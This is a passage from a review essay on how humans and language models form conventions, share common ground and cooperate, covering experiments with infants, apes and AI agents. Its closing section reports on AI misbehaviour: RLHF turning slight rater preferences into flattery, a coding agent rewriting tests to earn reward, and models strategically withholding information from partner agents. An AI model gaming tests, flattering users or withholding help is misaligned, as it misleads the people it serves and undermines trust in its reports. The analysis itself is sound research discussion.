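Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with GPT-5 in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. In their game, partners took turns describing one of ten tangrams, and both learned after each guess whether it was right. Each tangram came up five times.

| Pair | Correct, first time | Correct, fifth time | Words per description, first time | Words, fifth time |
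|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | between the other two | 30 |

The copies of GPT-5 began poorly and ended almost perfect, so they must have learned something from the earlier rounds, even though their descriptions got no shorter. Mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 improved much less, partly because the partners described the figures in different ways. Human pairs mostly used analogies, such as calling a figure an ice skater, while GPT-5 tended to list triangles and angles. When directing a person, GPT-5 also stuck no more closely to descriptions that had worked than to those that had not.

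Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to write briefly and use analogies. Its human partners now took it for a person 59% of the time, and messages in the mixed pairs were about as short as those between people. But the mixed pairs still made more mistakes than human pairs and reused fewer of the same words. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners must already interpret the figures in similar ways to agree on names for them. A person and a model may lack this similarity, which two copies of one model have.

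This also means that two copies could use the same words without having agreed on them. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested for this by pairing messages about the same tangram from two different games as if they came from partners. Both speakers had described the tangram before, but not to each other. In human conversations, about one turn in five contained an expression the partners shared, but such expressions were rare in the artificial pairs. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained a shared expression in both real and artificial pairs.

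That is good evidence that matching words do not show common ground between copies of a model, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 formed no agreements at all. GPT-5's messages were about eight times as long as people's, so almost any two of them would have had something in common. The models also had little opportunity to develop a short name for each tangram, because games ended as soon as a model broke the rules and each tangram came up fewer than twice on average, compared with about four times for human pairs.

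### Asking and repairing

Partners also have to notice when they do not understand each other. Zeng and colleagues report that Shaikh and colleagues (2025) classified grounding acts in logs of real conversations between people and language models. These acts include asking for clarification and acknowledging what someone has said. The models initiated them far less often than people did, and early grounding failures predicted trouble later in the conversation.

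GPT-5.2 checked too often in the basket game, where the prompt encouraged it to check. It asked for confirmation after nearly every description, even when only one basket could fit. How much people check depends on the purpose of the conversation. An air traffic controller needs to be certain that a pilot has understood, while two strangers chatting in a queue can let a misunderstanding pass. GPT-5.2 in this game, like the assistants that rarely ask, does not seem to be judging how much checking its partner needs.

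Models can also have difficulty repairing a misunderstanding after someone has pointed it out. In a 2026 study by Poelitz and colleagues, which Zeng and colleagues describe, GPT-4.1 solved puzzles with people. It sometimes failed to explain itself when they asked, or kept an assumption after they had corrected it. People were more likely to adopt its names for things than it was to adopt theirs, so shared vocabulary in such a conversation may come mostly from the person adapting to the model.

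### Training models to use shorter names

Television characters who first mention "the man who fixed the boiler" will soon call him something shorter. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used this habit to train two small open models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned more than once, and made about 21,000 pairs of possible continuations. The training favoured the short name over the original description when the script mentioned something again, but favoured the full description at first mention, so that the models would not use a short name before anyone could understand it. The models also learned to insert a marker whenever they were about to mention something again.

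Hua and colleagues then tested the models on a game with written words in place of pictures. The speaker had to describe one of four everyday objects without naming it, and each object came up six times. A dustpan, for instance, might be described as "the flat thing you sweep into". Before the training, models often used longer descriptions as the game went on. After the training, Gemma shortened its messages by 26% during the game, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama by 14%. The listener, another language model, also became more accurate as the game went on. The training had almost no effect on a test of general ability.

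People still did better, reaching 17 characters by the end. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Hua and colleagues excluded about a third of the participants, who kept changing their descriptions and had probably misunderstood the instructions. But the trained models had never practised this game, so the habit they learned from television dialogue had carried over to a different kind of task.

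Vaduguru and colleagues (2025), whose work Jones and colleagues describe, rewarded a model for being understood and penalized it for longer messages. The model and its human listeners then developed short shared names, although only the model spoke. This setup is closer to the human situation than copying dialogue is, because the model benefited from being brief.

Both results suggest that ordinary training doesn't teach models the habit of shortening names, but developers can add it fairly easily. The scripts show that text contains the pattern. Neither study trained models to tell when a partner has lost track and needs the longer description again.

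### Choosing the same word without talking

Common ground can also help people coordinate when they cannot communicate. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that two people who have to make the same choice without conferring can often do so by picking whatever stands out to both, now known as a Schelling point. What stands out depends on what each knows about the other.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test for pairs of identical models in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. In one scenario, one player plays a tailor and the other a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win only if they choose the same one. The best choice depends on what the players know, and the prompts tell both of them who knows what, which makes this much common knowledge.

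| What the players know | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches | The word fits both jobs |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's job, but not the other way round | scalpel | The surgeon can rely only on their own job, and the tailor can adapt |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle | The word does not depend on either job |

The second case requires the most careful reasoning about the partner. The tailor has to realize that "fabric" and "stitches" won't help, because the surgeon doesn't know their partner is a tailor. The surgeon has to trust their partner to work this out.

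Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten scenarios, with three kinds of prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the best choice in nearly every game of the first two kinds. When neither player knew the other's job, it struggled unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. Most other models succeeded in only about 20% to 30% of games with unequal knowledge. They were not merely guessing, since two players choosing at random would both pick the best word in about 6% of games. When neither player knew anything about the other, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the more helpful prompt and almost always failed without it.

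When the players had unequal knowledge, the most common mistake was that the better-informed player overlooked what the other didn't know. In the third case, at least one player usually chose the word for its own job. Some models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose the wrong word, like the models that report beliefs but do not act on them.

The third case has a flaw. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" in the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon, which would make "stitches" a sensible choice. Choosing the word for one's own job was still a mistake, but "bicycle" is less obviously right. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage, because it wrote the scenarios and the word lists reflect its own associations. Most of its rivals were small, with 1 billion to 31 billion parameters, and Rocca and colleagues did not test any people. The results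 show that at least one large model can handle unequal knowledge in a simple game, and that many smaller ones cannot reliably do this.

### Gaze and pointing

Infants and chimpanzees both follow gaze, but *GazeCoT* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that accept images still largely cannot tell where someone in a picture is looking. These models learn from captions that seldom mention such details, and many cut an image into square tiles, which can separate a face from the thing it is turned towards. Working out where a line of sight ends also takes spatial reasoning, which the models are generally poor at.

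Ye and colleagues added a separate program that estimates gaze. It draws a line on the image from a person's face to the point they seem to be looking at, and the model also receives a written description of what is at that point. This added 25 percentage points to accuracy at identifying what people were looking at. Scores on a broader test of social reasoning, which the researchers had built around gaze, rose by 10 points. Some of the models' mistakes about social scenes therefore came from failing to see what people were attending to, rather than from faulty reasoning.

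Seeing a scene from someone else's position may be harder. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 37 models pictures of a doll facing an arrangement of cans and asked what the doll would see. No model did better than chance, and larger models did no better than small ones. Many of the same models were good at recognising people's intentions in everyday scenes, and the best came close to human accuracy. Gao and colleagues think the models were answering from the camera's point of view, as young children answer from their own. All the models are from 2025 or earlier. The two tests also used very different kinds of picture, so some of the gap between the models' scores on them may reflect unfamiliar images.

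Even a model that read gaze perfectly from a photograph would be like Jane secretly watching John, because the person in the picture cannot respond. The SocialAI School, which Grgur Kovač and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a collection of small simulated worlds for studying exchanges between two partners. It is based on the ideas of Tomasello and another developmental psychologist, Jerome Bruner. In one of these worlds, a companion points to one of two objects, and an artificial agent has to use the right one to reach an apple.

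Agents trained by trial and error learned to follow a companion's pointing to objects they had practised with, such as boxes and levers. They also learned to open doors, but without a companion present. When the companion pointed to one of two doors, they failed to apply what they knew about pointing. Infants, by contrast, understand pointing in situations that are new to them. But these agents were small networks that learned everything inside the simulation, without the knowledge of people and objects that a language model gets from text.

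## Why humans inform and help one another

Two people who attend to the same things and share a lot of common ground still have little reason to talk unless they want to tell each other things. This cooperative motive may be the rarest of the three ingredients in the social account of language. Apes understand a good deal about what others want and have seen, but they seldom if ever use this knowledge to tell another ape something useful. Evolutionary theory suggests that this is because giving away information usually helps the listener but puts the speaker at a disadvantage.

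### When informing pays

An animal that shows another where food is uses time and energy, may attract predators and often ends up with less food. Listeners also take a risk, because anyone who can inform them can also mislead them. Suppose a listener gains 5 units from a true message and loses 20 from a false one. Listening then benefits him only if more than 80% of the messages are true. If speakers have no reason to be honest, listeners should stop listening, which leaves speakers with no reason to speak.

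Both problems shrink if the speaker has a stake in the listener's welfare, which means that she does better when he does. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, use a condition that one of them, Gilbert Roberts, had proposed earlier. If *s* is the helper's stake, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the helper, helping pays when

*sb* > *c*.

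If informing gives the listener 5 units and takes 1 from the speaker, the speaker benefits overall if her stake, *s*, is greater than 0.2. A speaker with a stake of 0.3 gains 1.5 units through the listener, which is more than she loses, while one with a stake of 0.1 gains only 0.5 and does better to keep quiet. A stake also discourages lying. If a lie would give the speaker 1 unit and take 5 from the listener, the speaker benefits only if her stake is below 0.2.

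Developers can train a language model to be helpful, but natural selection favours helping only if the recipient's gain, weighted by the helper's stake in the recipient, exceeds the helper's loss. This condition generalises Hamilton's rule, in which the stake is genetic relatedness. Long-term mates, regular partners and groupmates who help to watch for predators can also have a stake in one another.

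Many animals therefore have stakes above 0.2 in another individual, so a stake alone cannot explain why human communication is unusual. It also matters how much the recipient gains and how much the giver loses. A chimpanzee mother has a large stake in her infant, but when she gives away food, she loses a lot. In his 2008 lectures *Origins of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello describes a study of three mothers who rejected 50 of their infants' 84 attempts to get food from them. The mothers actively handed over food only 15 times, and it was always the less palatable part, such as the husk. Giving information takes less from the giver than giving food, but information is valuable only to a listener who lacks it and can use it.

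### Foraging together and raising children together

In Tomasello's original account, human ancestors gained a stake in one another's welfare because they had to find food together. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, place the start of this change about 2 million years ago, when ground-living monkeys may have outcompeted early humans for fruit. By about 400,000 years ago, people could not survive without foraging together. A hunter who will need her partner again has a reason to keep him alive and well. She also gains by telling him where the prey has gone, because they would both lose the meal if he went the wrong way. People who would not share the catch fairly had trouble finding partners.

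Foraging of this kind also makes information more valuable. *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality* (Planer, 2023) points out that hunters have to know an animal's tracks, droppings and movements, and that gatherers have to know when plants become available and sometimes how to remove their poisons. In the condition, *b* would have risen along with *s*. *Confrontational scavenging as a possible source for language and cooperation* (Bickerton and Szathmáry, 2011) proposes a different trigger, in which groups of human ancestors took carcasses from dangerous rivals.

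Infants point things out to people around their first birthday, many years before they can hunt, so foraging does not explain why the motive appears so early. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes raised this objection, and she and Sarah Hrdy proposed that the motive began with childcare. Among other living apes, mothers provide almost all the care. In human societies, fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of it after early infancy, a system that biologists call cooperative breeding. Human mothers could therefore have children closer together, but each infant then had to compete for the attention of several adults. The infants best at engaging adults would have received more care.

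*The emergence of emotionally modern humans* (Hrdy and Burkart, 2020) compares human infants with those of marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys that also breed cooperatively. Young marmosets babble in long streams, mostly around weaning, when they depend most on food from helpers. Adults are more likely to approach and interact with them when they babble.

Cooperative breeding has evolved many times, so it was not a hard step by itself. Hrdy and Burkart report that it occurs in 9% of bird species and perhaps 3% of mammal species. Marmosets have bred cooperatively for a long time without developing anything like language. Human ancestors, unlike marmosets, already had the powerful minds of apes, so the rare event may have been the combination of such minds with cooperative breeding.

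Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, argue that shared childcare came before the large human brain, because children with large brains develop slowly and mothers could not have raised enough of them without help. They also report that primates are more spontaneously generous in species that rely more on helpers. Planer is sceptical of this evidence because some of it comes from captive animals, marmoset groups consist of unusually close relatives, and many cooperative breeders outside the primates show no such generosity.

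Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera combine the two accounts. They accept that competition for care can explain why infants share attention, but not why adults developed conventions and norms. In their version, skills that won infants more care "migrated up" into adult life, where they were useful for foraging. Skills that adults needed also "migrated down", because children who started practising early became better foragers. Shared childcare and foraging supported each other, since a mother with help could gather more food and her helpers got some of it.

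### Planer's objections and his order of events

Planer thinks Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera are wrong that shared intentionality evolved first in infants. In their account, it arose when infants' new desire to share emotions combined with the ability of all great apes to understand others as having goals. But Tomasello also holds that people who share attention know together that they are doing so. This requires at least some reflexive metacognition, Planer's term for the ability to think about what another person thinks about one's own thoughts. If the desire to share was all that early human infants needed to gain, other apes must already have this ability, and Planer finds little or no evidence that they do.

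Human infants show early signs of wanting to be understood. Planer describes a 2010 experiment by Grosse and colleagues in which 18-month-olds asked an adult for a toy, such as a cow. Sometimes the adult handed over the cow but said that she could not give them the horse. The infants often repeated their request, even though she was giving them the toy they wanted. They did not repeat it when she understood them but refused.

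The objection is strong against Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, who themselves describe joint attention as recursive. It would be much weaker if Laing is right that joint attention can begin with eye contact, without any thoughts about thoughts.

Planer also argues that sharing attention could win an infant more care only if it made adults feel closer to the infant. In this account, adults did not share attention until later, so it is unclear why they would already have had such a specific response. Planer thinks this response evolved among adults who worked together, because people who attend to the same things can predict each other better and so make better partners. He doubts that chimpanzees respond this way.

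Wolf and Tomasello's video experiments weaken this second objection, because apes approached a person sooner after watching a video with her. Early human adults would have needed to respond in roughly this way. If this response evolved before the human line did, infants could have exploited it.

In Planer's alternative, adults led the way:

1. Adults who needed to forage together learned to coordinate, probably without any new genes.
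2. As they came to depend on foraging together, natural selection favoured reflexive thought and a tendency to bond over shared attention.
3. Shared childcare then favoured children who developed these abilities earlier, since they attracted more care.
4. Such children had more time to practise and learned more from adults, which led to still better abilities.

The learning in the last step helps explain why infants would develop a more demanding mind when they can also attract care by being plump or having an appealing face. Planer answers that sharing attention makes a baby a better learner, which plumpness does not.

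If the first step needed no new genes, several individuals could have started to cooperate at once, without first needing an improbable mutation. The order remains speculative because fossils do not show who shared attention with whom.

### Reputation and partner choice

Regular partners have a stake in each other, but that stake shrinks if they are easy to replace. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, models this with two partners who help each other in every round. If each gives up 1 unit to give the other 5, both gain 4 units a round. With a constant 90% chance of another round, they can expect ten rounds, worth 40 units to each.

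Suppose one partner can give up 1 unit of benefit to secretly protect the other from a danger, which raises his chance of remaining available to her from 90% to 95%. If having him available is worth 40 units to her, protecting him is worth 0.05 × 40 = 2 units, so she gains even if nobody ever finds out. But if she has a 60% chance of finding an equally good partner should she lose him, protecting him is worth only 0.8 units, less than the 1 unit she gives up, so she is better off not doing it.

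But if her partner and the possible replacement are watching, and both would stop cooperating with her if she did nothing, helping is worth about 39 units. Partner choice thus reduces secret help but usually increases help that others can see. Informing is mostly visible help, because at least the listener knows who spoke.

With the same figures, partner choice discourages lying. A liar would lose up to 40 units if the lie ended the partnership, so even a one-in-ten chance of discovery would outweigh a gain of 3. She would lose less if she could find a new partner who had not heard about the lie. Gossip prevents this, but it requires fairly rich communication, so reputation must have restrained the first speakers less than later ones. Early messages were probably easy to verify, though, since someone who follows a pointing finger to a bush soon knows whether there are berries on it.

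Listeners can also look for signs that a speaker has a stake in their welfare. Barclay and colleagues describe the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert. Martu women who hunt well give away much of their catch and often take home only a small portion. This generosity is worthwhile for a woman who values the people she feeds and will honor their trust, but not for one who plans to betray them. Women who share more tend to hunt with each other.

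Concern for reputation cannot fully explain why people inform each other now. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera cite an experiment in which five-year-olds, but not chimpanzees, tried to manage their reputations. Children start informing others much earlier, at about age one.

### Infants who point to inform

Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2006), in *Twelve- and 18-month-olds point to provide information for others*, tested whether infants point to help someone who is looking for something. An infant watched an adult staple papers and handle another object. The adult left, and a second adult moved both objects to shelves. The first adult came back with more papers and looked around in puzzlement without speaking. Most 12-month-olds pointed to the stapler, and pointed to it much more than to the other object. They did not whine or reach for it, and they stopped pointing once the adult had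 it.

An infant might have pointed at the stapler just to see more stapling. In *Twelve-month-olds communicate helpfully and appropriately for knowledgeable and ignorant partners* (2008), Liszkowski, Carpenter and Tomasello therefore used two objects that the adult needed for the same activity. She knew where one was but had not seen the other fall. Infants pointed more often to the one she had not seen fall, so they took account of what she knew as well as what she needed.

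Southgate, van Maanen and Csibra propose in *Infant Pointing* that infants of this age point to learn from adults, not to help them. Their proposal fits the search experiments less well than the puppet experiments, because an infant who wanted to hear about an object would have no obvious reason to prefer the one the adult had lost. But infants may also enjoy taking part in what adults are doing, and in these experiments that is hard to distinguish from a wish to help.

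Some apes point for humans, so they can be tested in a similar way. Tomasello describes a study he did with Bullinger and Kaminski in which apes and children could point to a tool that a person needed. In some sessions the person used the tool to get something for the ape or child, and in others for herself. The apes pointed reliably only when they would benefit. The children pointed equally often in both cases, although some were a little upset that the reward was not for them. These results are compatible with the finding that bonobos point more for an ignorant partner, because those bonobos also point to get food.

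Tomasello argues that ape and monkey calls are not meant to inform either, since the animals give alarm calls even when the whole group is already looking at the predator. Hrdy and Burkart draw a less stark contrast and say that vervet monkeys change their calls depending on who is listening. But an animal could do this without wanting to help, for instance because it benefits from having certain companions nearby.

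### Toddlers and chimpanzees that help

Chimpanzees are more helpful when someone needs an object or an action than when they need information. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months in ten situations where an adult had a problem. For example, he dropped a marker and tried but failed to reach it, or bumped into a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. In matching control situations, he threw the marker down on purpose or bumped into the cabinet while trying to put the magazines on top.

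In six of the ten tasks, the infants performed the helpful action significantly more often than in the control situation, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and in 84% of cases they did so within the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or mentioned the problem.

Three young human-raised chimpanzees faced similar problems with a familiar caretaker. All three handed her things she was reaching for, but they did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem.

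| Chimpanzee | Objects retrieved when she reached for them (out of 13) | Objects retrieved in control trials (out of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | 5 | 0 |
| Alexandra | 10 | 3 |
| Annet | 9 | 0 |

People had rewarded the chimpanzees in earlier research for handing over objects, so Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees with a person they hardly knew and compared them with 36 infants. When the person reached for an object, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 infants handed it over at least once. Offering a reward made no difference in either group. The infants helped more quickly, while the chimpanzees often waited until the person called their name and looked back and forth between them and the object.

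In another of their experiments, a chimpanzee could release a chain to let an unrelated groupmate into a room with food. The nine chimpanzees tested released the chain in 67% of the first two trials and 89% of the last two. When the food was behind a different door, so releasing the chain didn't help, the rate fell from 56% to 39%. The helpers did not beg for the food afterwards.

These results suggest that chimpanzees have some willingness to help, so that willingness is unlikely to have been the late hard step. But humans help in more kinds of situation, and they help by informing. Chimpanzees are also much less generous when they can get food themselves. Tomasello describes experiments in which a chimpanzee could pull in food for itself alone or, with the same effort, food for itself and a neighbour. The chimpanzees chose more or less at random.

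Young children may help others without their parents teaching them to. In one of Tomasello and Warneken's experiments, twenty-month-olds who had received a toy each time they helped later helped less than those who had received nothing. Psychologists usually interpret this pattern as a sign that people already found the activity rewarding in itself. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* reports that experimenters have found such helping in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, although how often infants help varies between cultures.

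### A helpful point and a competitor's reach

Tomasello's claim that apes do not understand helpful pointing comes from the object-choice task, in which an experimenter hides food in one of several containers and then points to the right one. Apes follow the point to the container but, unlike 14-month-old infants, do not use it to find what is hidden. Tomasello suggests that apes rarely meet anyone who helps them find food, so they have no reason to assume that the experimenter is trying to help.

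Apes choose the right container more often when a rival reaches for it than when a helpful person points to it. Hare and Tomasello (2004) compared the two situations in four experiments, reported in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*. The reach and the point look similar, and both indicate the right container. The apes' difficulty with the helpful point therefore cannot come from a general inability to use people's actions as cues.

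The difference may have other causes. Competition may make apes pay closer attention. A reach is also a familiar action with an obvious goal, while a point is a human convention that a captive ape may seldom have had reason to use. Infants have had months of practice with adults who point things out to them, so the apes' failure could reflect their upbringing rather than their species. Captivity alone is a less convincing explanation, because the apes in both versions of the test were captive.

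Test design also affects whether chimpanzees cooperate. Melis, Hare and Tomasello gave pairs of chimpanzees a board of food that they could pull in only by working together. The chimpanzees did poorly when the food was piled in the middle, but much better when it was divided between the two ends. They evidently understood the task but expected a fight over the food. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) gave each of two chimpanzees the tool that the other needed. According to *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, the chimpanzees helped more when their partner begged. An experiment in which the partner cannot ask may therefore underestimate how willing chimpanzees are to help. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* adds that the case for a difference between humans and apes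 rests largely on comparing apes with children from Western, industrialised societies.

Captivity may also reduce the motive to help. *Higher social tolerance in wild versus captive common marmosets* attributes wild marmosets' greater tolerance to their greater dependence on one another. If the same is true of chimpanzees, those that keepers feed every day have less reason to help their groupmates than wild ones do, because they depend on them less. Experiments with captive apes would then underestimate how cooperative the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans was.

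## Goals, cooperation and commitment in AI systems

Human ancestors who depended on one another gained by helping and informing each other, which is probably how the cooperative motive evolved. AI systems have no such history. Companies train them to be useful and, as of 2026, also run them as agents on long tasks, alone or in teams. These agents often behave cooperatively, but they could do so without wanting to help anyone or sharing a goal.

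### Goals and feedback control

In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) describes agents as feedback control systems. A squirrel that wants a nut on a distant branch picks a route, jumps, notices that it has fallen short and tries another way. *The Evolution of Agency* traces how such control grew more complex in four stages. Early vertebrates were goal-directed agents, the first mammals became intentional ones, ancestral apes became rational ones, and early humans began to form shared agencies.

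Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that AI researchers who want more human-like systems could learn from human evolution. In his account, our animal ancestors had several distinct architectures before humans formed shared agencies and coordinated them through language. Developers of language models have worked in nearly the opposite order, starting with language and then building agents around it.

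An agent of this kind consists of a language model and a program that runs it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program. When a task or message arrives, the program passes it to the model, which can respond with a request to run a command, edit a file or write to another agent. The program carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the model makes no more requests. An agent repairing software can therefore run the tests, read the errors, change the code and rerun the tests. This fits Tomasello's description of feedback control, since the agent has a goal, chooses actions and corrects them.

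*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that such a program turns prediction into control, but contrasts this arrangement with the brain. Brains embed prediction in layers of feedback control, and the consequences of action keep those layers calibrated. In a language-model agent, much of the control lies in the surrounding program, outside the trained network. The contrast is weaker for models trained by reinforcement on whole tasks, because that training adjusts the network according to whether its actions worked.

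A more lasting difference is that an animal's goals serve its own needs, while an AI agent usually gets its goal from a user and drops it when the task ends. This doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation, since helping someone means taking on their goal.

*Evolutionary foundations of social identity* defines shared agency as partners pursuing a joint goal and regulating each other's behaviour as well as their own.

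Agents can coordinate without joint goals or commitments. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), researchers gave agents a place to store notes, described it as for their own convenience and never mentioned that other agents existed. When a partner had left an intermediate result there, all four models tested for this read it. They were less consistent about leaving their own results. Gemini 3.7 Flash never did so in 100 trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 did in 9 of 50. The agents benefited from each other's work, but the experiment didn't require them to know that they had a partner.

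### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned. A market price, for example, condenses the knowledge of many buyers and sellers into one number. Farrell and colleagues think it is a mistake to regard large models mainly as agents. An agent, in their view, acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world and forms new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not do this, but they do not expect larger models to start doing it.

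On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the people who rated the model's answers during training. Any cooperative motive in the exchange is theirs. A cookbook is helpful in the same way, because its author wanted to help cooks.

The comparison works well for a model that answers a single question, but less well for agents that test their own ideas and discard those that fail. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many agents produced the solution together in September 2026, when there was no published solution for them to retrieve.

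Users now deal with the larger system that contains the network. Farrell and colleagues could reply that the network is still a cultural technology and that only the larger system acts, but this would not show that users are dealing only with a technology. Their point about motives is harder to dismiss, because an agent can pursue a goal very effectively without caring about the person who set it. Whether it serves that person depends on what its training rewarded.

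### What training for helpfulness rewards

Developers vary the details, but a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works roughly like this:

1. The model learns to predict text, and then to imitate examples of good answers.
2. It writes two or more answers to the same request, and a human rater chooses the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
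4. Further training makes the language model more likely to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

If answers A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))).

Suppose that a man asks whether his business plan is sound. Answer A is encouraging, and answer B points out that he will run out of money by spring. If 60% of raters prefer A, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the standard version of step 4, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by

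e^((*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/*β*),

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. With *β* = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that was equally likely to give either answer now gives the encouraging one about 98% of the time. A slight preference among raters has become a strong habit in the model.

A man who asks a model for financial advice wants to avoid losing his savings, but the raters whose choices are used to train the model judge its advice before anyone has acted on it. The training therefore rewards the model for approval, whatever happens to the man later. By contrast, a forager who depends on her partner for food goes hungry if she sends him the wrong way.

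In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably contributed to the problem.

Developers can narrow the gap by asking raters to check facts, training on written principles, or rewarding results that a program can verify. For example, a coding agent might earn its reward when its software passes a set of tests. But the tests are also only a substitute for what the user wants, and the agent can earn the same reward by rewriting them so that the software passes.

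A model can also change people's beliefs without trying to inform them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for assigned positions on British policy. Elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

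The advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information faster. But the models argued for positions that people had assigned them, so the experiment is no evidence that they would offer something useful without being asked.

### Behaviour, disposition and commitment

A model that explains how to fix a leaking tap behaves helpfully. It has a stable disposition to help if it keeps helping when the wording, the partner or the incentives change. Most measures of helpfulness cover only behaviour, so finding evidence of a disposition requires changing the situation. A joint commitment also requires two parties who can hold each other to what they agreed to do.

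In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents share information when they lose nothing by doing so. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed four pieces to complete a task. Agents kept any piece they sent to another. All ten were prompted to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. In Roberts's condition for helping, *sb* > *c*, the cost *c* is zero here, so any positive stake in the others would be enough.

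The researchers also ran one version in which a program made all the requests and agents only had to respond, and another in which the program answered all the requests for them. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of what perfect cooperation would achieve.

| Model | Requests answered, ordinary version | Tasks, ordinary version | Tasks, program asks | Tasks, program answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
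| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108% | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88% | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 95% | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45% | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 60% | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini's figure exceeds 100% because it also sent information nobody had requested. The last three models did well when they did not have to answer anyone, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information. Some agents described withholding as a deliberate strategy in their written reasoning. A small bonus for sharing helped.

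That conclusion fits GPT-5-mini, which answered fewer than half of the requests even in the ordinary version. It fits o3-mini poorly, because that model answered nearly all requests from other agents and did much worse only when the program made the requests automatically. Something about the automatic requests may have confused it. All of these models date from 2025, but the results show that telling them to cooperate did not reliably make them do so, even when they lost nothing by it.

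Cooperation can also depend on how much an agent remembers. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one earlier round and 25% when it could see 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated in every round in both cases.

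Gemma's constancy is not clearly a better disposition, since people do not cooperate unconditionally either. In studies of the same game, human players typically cooperate 20% to 50% of the time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that all twelve models it tested fell outside this range, cooperating either far more than people or not at all. A model that always cooperates may be reliably generous, or it may always choose the option that sounds nicer. Someone who wants a partner rather than a benefactor also needs to know whether the model would object to being exploited.

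Joint commitment includes objecting when a partner breaks it, which children do from about the age of three. Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020) describe how children protest in this way and put the "we" ahead of the "me".

The arrangement between a person and an assistant is much more one-sided. If a user and a model agree to plan a holiday for under £1,000 and the model suggests a hotel that costs more, the user can complain, and the model will usually apologise and look for another. If the user abandons the plan halfway, the model has no comparable claim on the user. Developers could train the model to protest, but the protest would express a joint commitment only if the user had owed the model something.

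### Whether models perform speech acts

People often make joint commitments by talking. When one person says "Want to?" and the other replies "Sure", the second person agrees to do something as well as conveying information. Philosophers call such acts speech acts, which also include assertions, requests and promises. If a model cannot perform speech acts, it does not commit itself to anything by replying "Sure".

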